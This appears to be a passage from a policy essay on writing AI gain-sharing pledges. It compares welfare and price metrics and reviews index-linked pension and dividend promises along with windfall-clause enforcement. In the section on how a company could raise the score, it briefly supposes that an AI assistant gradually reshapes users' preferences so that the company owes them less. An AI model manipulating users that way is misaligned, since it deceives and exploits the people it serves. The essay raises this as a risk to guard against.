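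The most familiar explanation is that people get used to being richer. In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, one of the trial's researchers calls this a "very strong contender" but stresses that there are others. Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Someone who bought a car might have had it broken into. Incomes rose in both groups, so the payment made less difference by the end. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic. OpenResearch noted in its report, quoted by Futurism, that cash alone can't solve problems such as "the high cost of housing". That would be a serious limitation if AI had doubled rents.

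A shorter trial found no improvement even at the start. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave 5,243 Americans in poverty a single payment of $2,000 or $500, or nothing (*How effective is more money?*). The payments increased spending, but surveys over the next 15 weeks found no evidence of better psychological or financial well-being. Experts and ordinary people had predicted that the money would help.

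If welfare means satisfied preferences, the OpenResearch payments look much more successful, because nobody turned them down and recipients could choose to work less or buy more. The researcher makes this point too, but notes that life satisfaction, the survey measure closest to the preference view, showed no lasting gain either. A drafter who finds it absurd to call three years of extra money worthless has good reason to prefer equivalent income to a satisfaction score.

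### Putting a price on life satisfaction

The British government has a standard way to convert satisfaction scores into money. Its unit is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year, which economists call a WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the lower figure comes from the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the higher one from research on income and satisfaction.

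Suppose a company spends £6 million on a programme that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by half a point for a year. The benefit is worth £6.5 million at the central value of £13,000 per point per year, which is more than the programme costs, but only £5 million at the lower value of £10,000. A pledge that used this unit would have to specify the value in advance and update it with a price index. State of Life's *Social impact made simpler* (2024) puts the central value at £15,300 after adjusting for inflation.

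The £13,000 is the Treasury's estimate of what a one-point rise in life satisfaction is worth, and producing that rise can cost a very different amount. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, someone who earns five times as much needs five times as much extra money for the same improvement. The OpenResearch trial suggests that even a large sum may not produce a lasting improvement. A company could therefore owe far more under a promise to raise satisfaction by one point than under a promise to pay £13,000.

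The unit also treats every point as equally valuable, so raising a miserable person from 2 to 3 counts the same as raising a contented person from 8 to 9. Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that adding up satisfaction scores assumes a specific view about distribution that many people would reject. A pledge could give more weight to points at the bottom of the scale, but the company would have to defend the weights.

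### Losing work that mattered

Suppose AI takes over all of a bookkeeper's work and a fund replaces all the lost wages. A purchasing power metric would show no loss. Rawls's list of primary goods would show one, but it would show the same loss for a colleague who hated the job and was glad to leave. Only a welfare metric can reflect what the work meant to each of them.

The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* notes that people in work generally report higher well-being than people without it. This is a reason to expect that losing work lowers well-being on average, though the difference may partly arise because happier and healthier people find it easier to keep a job. The OpenResearch trial suggests that less work isn't always bad, since its recipients chose to work less and mostly used the time for leisure. But they chose to give up two hours a week, which is very different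 from losing a profession.

Equivalent income can measure the bookkeeper's loss in money. Suppose the bookkeeper considers having the old job at a wage of 70 just as good as living without it on 100. If we take having such a job as the reference, the bookkeeper's equivalent income has fallen from 100 to 70, although their actual income is the same. If the bookkeeper always values the job in proportion to income, the fund would have to pay about 143 to make up for losing it. The equivalent income of the colleague who hated the job would have risen.

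Fleurbaey discusses a different reference, in which nobody works. Each job is then worth the unearned income that would be just as good as having the job. The bookkeeper's old job was worth 143 and the new situation is worth 100, so the fall is again 30%. With either reference, the fund would have to ask people what they would have accepted. Some might exaggerate if their payment depended on the answer, so the average answer from a survey of people who don't stand to gain would be safer.

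### How a company could raise the score

A company that owes money whenever satisfaction is low has a reason to influence how people answer the survey. It could hold the survey in summer or just after a payment arrives. Fleurbaey notes that quick questions about life satisfaction often reflect a person's current mood. The company could also ask about satisfaction after several cheerful questions, or leave out people who have stopped replying, who may be the unhappiest.

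An AI company could also raise recipients' welfare by changing what they want, since they might talk to its products every day. Cohen observes that one way to satisfy more of your preferences is to cultivate preferences that are easier to satisfy. An assistant that gradually persuaded tenants to care less about space and more about automated entertainment would raise their welfare on either definition. The company would then owe them less, even though their flats were no bigger. Equivalent income offers little protection against this, because it relies on the same preferences.

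Some of these problems have practical solutions. The contract could set the survey's questions and dates in advance and require a national statistics office to run it. The office could compare recipients with similar people who don't receive payments or use the company's products, as the OpenResearch trial compared its two groups. But if everyone uses AI assistants, this comparison may be impossible.

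Measuring welfare more accurately would also be more intrusive. Cohen imagines an official from a Ministry of Equality at the door, asking, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" An AI company might be able to estimate the answer from people's conversations. That would be cheaper than a survey, but it would give the company that owes the money a detailed record of how each recipient feels.

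## What happened to earlier promises tied to an index

Governments and employers have tied payments to published figures for decades. In several well-known cases, a rule that looked sensible led to payments far larger or smaller than people expected. These cases are evidence of what can happen when a promise depends on a metric.

### British pensions: prices or earnings

Until 1980, Britain raised its state pension each year in line with prices or average earnings, whichever rose faster. The Social Security Act 1980 tied it to prices alone from that November, according to a written answer in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament. Pensioners could still buy what they had bought before, but wages rose faster than prices, so the basic pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings in 1979 to about a sixth by the 2000s.

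The government gained most from the change. According to estimates in Hansard (1997), keeping the old rule would have cost an extra £0.2 billion in 1980–81, rising to £10.9 billion in 1997–98. The total over the eighteen years is about £98 billion at 1997–98 prices. The net saving was probably smaller, because some poorer pensioners claimed other benefits instead.

Following the price rule exactly could also be politically embarrassing. In April 2000, the state pension rose by just 75p a week because inflation was 1.1%. The outcry led the government to add £5 the next year, according to the pensions consultancy LCP's *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock*.

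Since 2011, a "triple lock" has raised the UK state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. In April 2027, pensions will rise by 3.9%, in line with earnings, and most other benefits by 3.5%, in line with prices (McFadden, 2026, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*). The same review freezes the limits on housing support for private tenants, so tenants already at the limit will have to cover any rent increase themselves.

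The triple lock has cost far more than the government expected. The official forecaster now puts the cost at £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, up from an original forecast of £5.2 billion, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *Unsustainable, unpredictable, and unfair* (2025). The Labour MP Torsten Bell attributes the problem to a "ratchet effect" (Bell (2026), in *The Future of the Triple Lock*).

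If prices rise by 8% and earnings by 2% in one year, and the reverse happens the next, both end up 10.2% higher. A pension that rises each year by the higher of the two ends up 16.6% higher. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2023) calculated that the UK state pension would have been about 11% lower if it had followed either prices or earnings alone since 2011.

A ratchet can be a reasonable way to make up for past losses, and Bell notes that the new state pension should reach a record of just over 30% of average earnings in 2029–30. But how fast the pension catches up depends on how much inflation and wages fluctuate, not on what pensioners need.

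Governments have also changed the rule when it became expensive. When earnings growth reached about 8% after the pandemic lockdowns, the government set aside the earnings link for a year (Age UK, *Triple lock and the state pension*, 2021). In September 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the triple lock would change from April 2030 and that the savings would help fund social care (Self, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*, 2026).

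### A US formula that counted inflation twice

In 1972, the US Congress made Social Security pensions rise automatically with consumer prices. This worked as intended for people who had already retired. But each increase also raised the percentages used to calculate new pensions from past wages, and inflation was already pushing up those wages.

Suppose a new pension is 40% of a worker's average wage, and prices and wages both rise by 10%. Once the worker's record fully reflects the higher wages, the pension is 10% higher. If the percentage also rises from 40% to 44%, the pension is 21% higher.

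Congress expected prices to rise by 2.75% a year and wages by 5%, according to Kelley and Humphreys's *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*. But inflation averaged nearly 8% in the 1970s, and wages didn't keep up. In 1975, an expert panel found that Social Security taxes would have to rise by 55% to pay for the promised benefits. The panel attributed about half the shortfall to the formula and half to population changes, mainly lower birth rates.

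An average earner who retired at 65 in 1974 received Social Security benefits worth 42% of their final earnings, up from 34% in 1970, according to the Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, which Congress set up in 1992. Congress had voted for those increases, since automatic ones didn't begin until 1975. But forecasts showed the automatic formula would raise the figure to 60% by 2020, and some low earners would have received more in retirement than they had earned at work.

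Congress corrected the formula in 1977. The new version adjusts past wages for growth in average wages, takes fixed percentages of the adjusted wages, and applies price increases only from age 62.

People born before 1917 kept the old formula, and those who worked well past 62 gained most. People born in 1917 or the few years after often received less than slightly older people with similar careers, and many campaigned for larger payments. The Commission agreed that the gap was real but blamed it on overgenerous payments to the older group. It thought Congress should probably have limited those payments in 1977.

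Drafters can catch this kind of error by doubling every price, wage and profit on paper and checking that the payment also doubles. A pledge of 1% of a company's profits, adjusted for inflation, fails this test because the payment doubles with profits and then doubles again with the adjustment, so the company owes four times as much.

### The index that statisticians disowned

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) rises about 1 percentage point a year faster than the measure official statisticians prefer, because of flaws in its method. After twenty years, a pension linked to RPI is about 22% larger than one linked to the preferred measure. The statisticians now advise against using RPI but still publish it because so many contracts refer to it.

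The children's charity Barnardo's had promised pensions that rose with the retail prices index (RPI), up to 5% a year. It wanted to switch to the lower consumer prices index, which would have let it reduce its pension deficit, as City AM's *Barnardo’s loses pension scheme appeal in Supreme Court* reported. The pension scheme's rules allowed "any replacement adopted by the Trustees". But the UK Supreme Court (2018), in *Barnardo’s (Appellant) v Buckinghamshire and others (Respondents)*, ruled that the trustees could adopt a new index only after the authorities had replaced RPI, which the authorities had not done.

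The judges followed the wording closely, partly because pension rules last for decades and give rights to people who never negotiated them. Both points also apply to a pledge to share AI gains, so a drafter shouldn't expect a court to fix vague wording later.

The pension scheme of BT, the telecoms company, had a more flexible rule, which allowed a new index if RPI "becomes inappropriate". BT argued that it could decide when that had happened. The Court of Appeal (2018), in *British Telecommunications Plc v BT Pension Scheme Trustees Ltd & Anor*, held that a court must settle any dispute about this. BT lost, although the head of the statistics authority had called RPI "not an appropriate method for calculating inflation". The judges accepted that a poor measure of inflation could still be appropriate for this scheme.

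The judgment also quotes the Royal Statistical Society's complaint that the government often used the lower index to raise benefits and the higher one to raise rail fares and student loan repayments. A company that could choose its index after signing a pledge would also be tempted to pick whichever one favored it.

The statisticians eventually decided that from 2030 they would calculate RPI in the same way as their preferred index. Large pension funds went to court, arguing that the decision had reduced the value of their RPI-linked government bonds by £90–100 billion and would cost many pensioners 4% to 9% of their lifetime benefits. They lost, according to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *The Queen (on the application of BT Pensions Scheme Trustees Limited)* (2022). The court held that the statistics authority's job was to produce good statistics, not to weigh up who would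 gain or lose.

The terms of bonds issued since 2005 provide for a new index only if RPI "ceases to be published". RPI will still be published under the same name when it gets an entirely new method in 2030, so that protection won't apply. Bonds issued between 1981 and 2002 had a stronger clause, which let investors demand early repayment after a fundamental change that harmed them. The main winners from the 2030 change are the government, which will pay less interest, and employers with RPI-linked pensions.

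### Alaska: a formula without a right to payment

Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. State law sets the total payout at roughly 10.5% of the fund's income over five years. The state followed this formula until 2016, when low oil prices had left a large gap in its budget. The governor vetoed about half the payout, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

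Three current and former state senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the payment each year, regardless of the formula. Politicians have decided the amount ever since, and in 2025 it was $1,000. This benefited the state budget and well-off residents who might otherwise have paid more tax. Poor families with several children lost the largest share of their income.

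The metric worked. The fund had the money and anyone could calculate the dividend, but residents had no legal right to receive it. Recipients of Anthropic's fund would be in a similar position if the board kept discretion over payments.

### What a clause needs

A clause should use a published figure that neither side controls and name a replacement in case publication stops. It also needs a rule for major revisions, because an index's method can change while its name stays the same. A court must be able to calculate what the promiser owes if it breaks the promise.

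A pledge might link payments to an official price index for the poorest fifth of households. If a new method changed the measured inflation rate by more than half a percentage point, an independent arbitrator named in the contract would decide whether to keep the index or switch to its successor. Either way, the new figures would apply only to future increases, so nobody's payment would jump on the day of the change.

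Some metrics meet these requirements more easily than others:

| | Price index | Bundle of goods | Welfare survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure neither side controls | A national statistics office can publish it | An outsider can measure floor space, but the quality of AI services is harder to judge | A national office can run the survey, but the company's products may influence the answers |
| A successor | Another official index | A substitute the contract names | Another survey, whose scores may not be comparable |
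| A rule for revisions | The arbitrator compares the old and new methods | The contract updates the standard of each good | The office asks both sets of questions for a time |
| A remedy | The sum owed minus the sum paid | The cost of buying the missing goods | Unclear, unless the contract sets a price per point |

In the example economy, a company that promises 40 units of scarce goods and delivers 30 owes the price of the other ten, which is 20 at the new prices. A one-point rise in life satisfaction has no market price. The contract could set damages at the Treasury's value of £13,000 per point per year, but the company would then effectively be promising money.

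### Why windfall clauses are hard to enforce

Even a clause with a good metric may be hard to enforce before any windfall arrives. When someone breaks a contract, English courts normally award enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the promise. But they ignore potential losses they consider too speculative.

Suppose a company that has signed a windfall clause sells its most promising AI to a company that hasn't. Without the sale, the seller would have had a 30% chance of earning $2 trillion in a year and owing $180 billion under the clause. The lost claim for that year was worth $54 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% might award $1.8 billion, and one who thought the loss purely speculative might award nothing.

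This is a problem for O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument, which relies on a windfall being unlikely. The company could cite that low probability in court to argue that breaking the promise cost the recipients very little.

A court can sometimes order a company to do what it promised instead of paying damages. English courts generally won't do this if the company received nothing in return or money would be an adequate remedy. They also won't force the company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, such as the buyer of the AI. A company might therefore decide that breaking its promise is worth the risk. If it expects a one-in-five chance of having to pay the $180 billion, the breach costs it $36 billion on average, plus legal fees and damage to its reputation.

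The problem is less serious once audited profits have passed the trigger, because the windfall function then gives an exact sum and the court doesn't need to guess how likely the windfall was. The company could still hide profits or move them elsewhere, so the contract should give an outside auditor access to its accounts.

Drafters could reduce the earlier risk by requiring anyone who buys the company's AI to take on the pledge. They could also appoint experts in advance to value a lost claim, though the company would probably insist on some who doubt that AI will produce a windfall. Promising shares may be better, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

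Someone independent of the company must also be able to sue if it breaks its promise. In O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause proposal, the company contracts with the organisation that distributes the money. If the company controlled that organisation, recipients might have nobody to enforce the promise.

### Rules that combine two metrics

A pledge can combine two indices to protect recipients from the weaknesses of either one. Suppose a payment starts at 100 and the changes in the example economy take ten years. With σ at 1, the average cost of living falls to 44.7. Wages either stay at 100 or fall to 20.

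| Each year, the payment follows | After ten years, if wages stay at 100 | After ten years, if wages fall to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 45 | 45 |
| Wages | 100 | 20 |
| The average of the two changes | 67 | 30 |
| The better of the two changes | 100 | 45 |
| The triple lock | 128 | 128 |

The Intergenerational Foundation recommends raising the British pension by the average of price and earnings growth, after some years of increases capped at inflation. Averaging spreads the risk, but in a commitment to share AI gains it leaves recipients below their old standard of living if wages collapse. Using the higher of the two rates prevents this, at least for the average household, but the company always has to pay the larger increase. The triple lock adds a minimum increase of 2.5% a year, which the company has to pay even while average prices fall, so recipients end up with almost three times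 the old average standard of living.

A pledge can follow whichever index rises more without creating a ratchet if it compares the total change in each index since signing, instead of the change each year. In the example where prices and earnings alternate between rising 8% and 2%, the payment would rise by 10.2% over the two years instead of 16.6%. The "smoothed earnings link" that the Institute for Fiscal Studies proposes would have a similar effect. The government would set the pension at a target share of average earnings. If prices rose faster than earnings, the pension would keep up with prices, then return to its target share as earnings caught up.

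A company could also combine a guaranteed minimum with a share of its profits. Suppose AI companies together promise each household two scarce units plus 10% of profits, and they keep a third of their sales as profit. If everyone spends like the example household, they would owe:

| | Profit per household | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI changes prices | 16.7 | 3.7 | 22% |
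| After, σ = 0.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 76% |
| After, σ = 1 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 34% |
| After, σ = 2 | 31.7 | 7.2 | 23% |

The minimum payment takes up the largest share of profits when profits are lowest. The companies could cap payments at half of profits, but households would then receive about 3 when σ is 0.5, which is less than the two scarce units cost. The companies would protect both sides better by buying land or housing when they sign.

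### How AI could be different

Most of these promises failed after fairly small price changes. The RPI's flaw added about 1% a year to measured inflation, and US prices rose by nearly 8% a year in the 1970s. In the example economy, by contrast, scarce goods become 35% more expensive relative to automated goods every year if the changes take ten years.

Average prices could also fall, which drafters of older promises rarely had to consider. Barnardo's pensions rise with RPI, by up to 5% a year, but don't fall with it. Under the same rule, a pledge that started at 100 would still pay 100 if the average cost of living fell from 100 to 44.7. If the pledge followed rents instead, and rents doubled in ten years, the cap would limit the payment to 163.

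The promisers are different too. Unlike a company, a government can raise taxes to keep an expensive promise or pass a law to escape it. If a company goes bankrupt, recipients may get very little, however well the clause is written.

Repairs may also come too late. Congress took five years to fix the 1972 formula, and the change to RPI will take effect eleven years after the statisticians decided on it. If relative prices changed by 35% a year, they would change about 4.5-fold in five years and 27-fold in eleven. A pledge about AI would therefore need frequent reviews on fixed dates, with a default adjustment that takes effect if the two sides can't agree.
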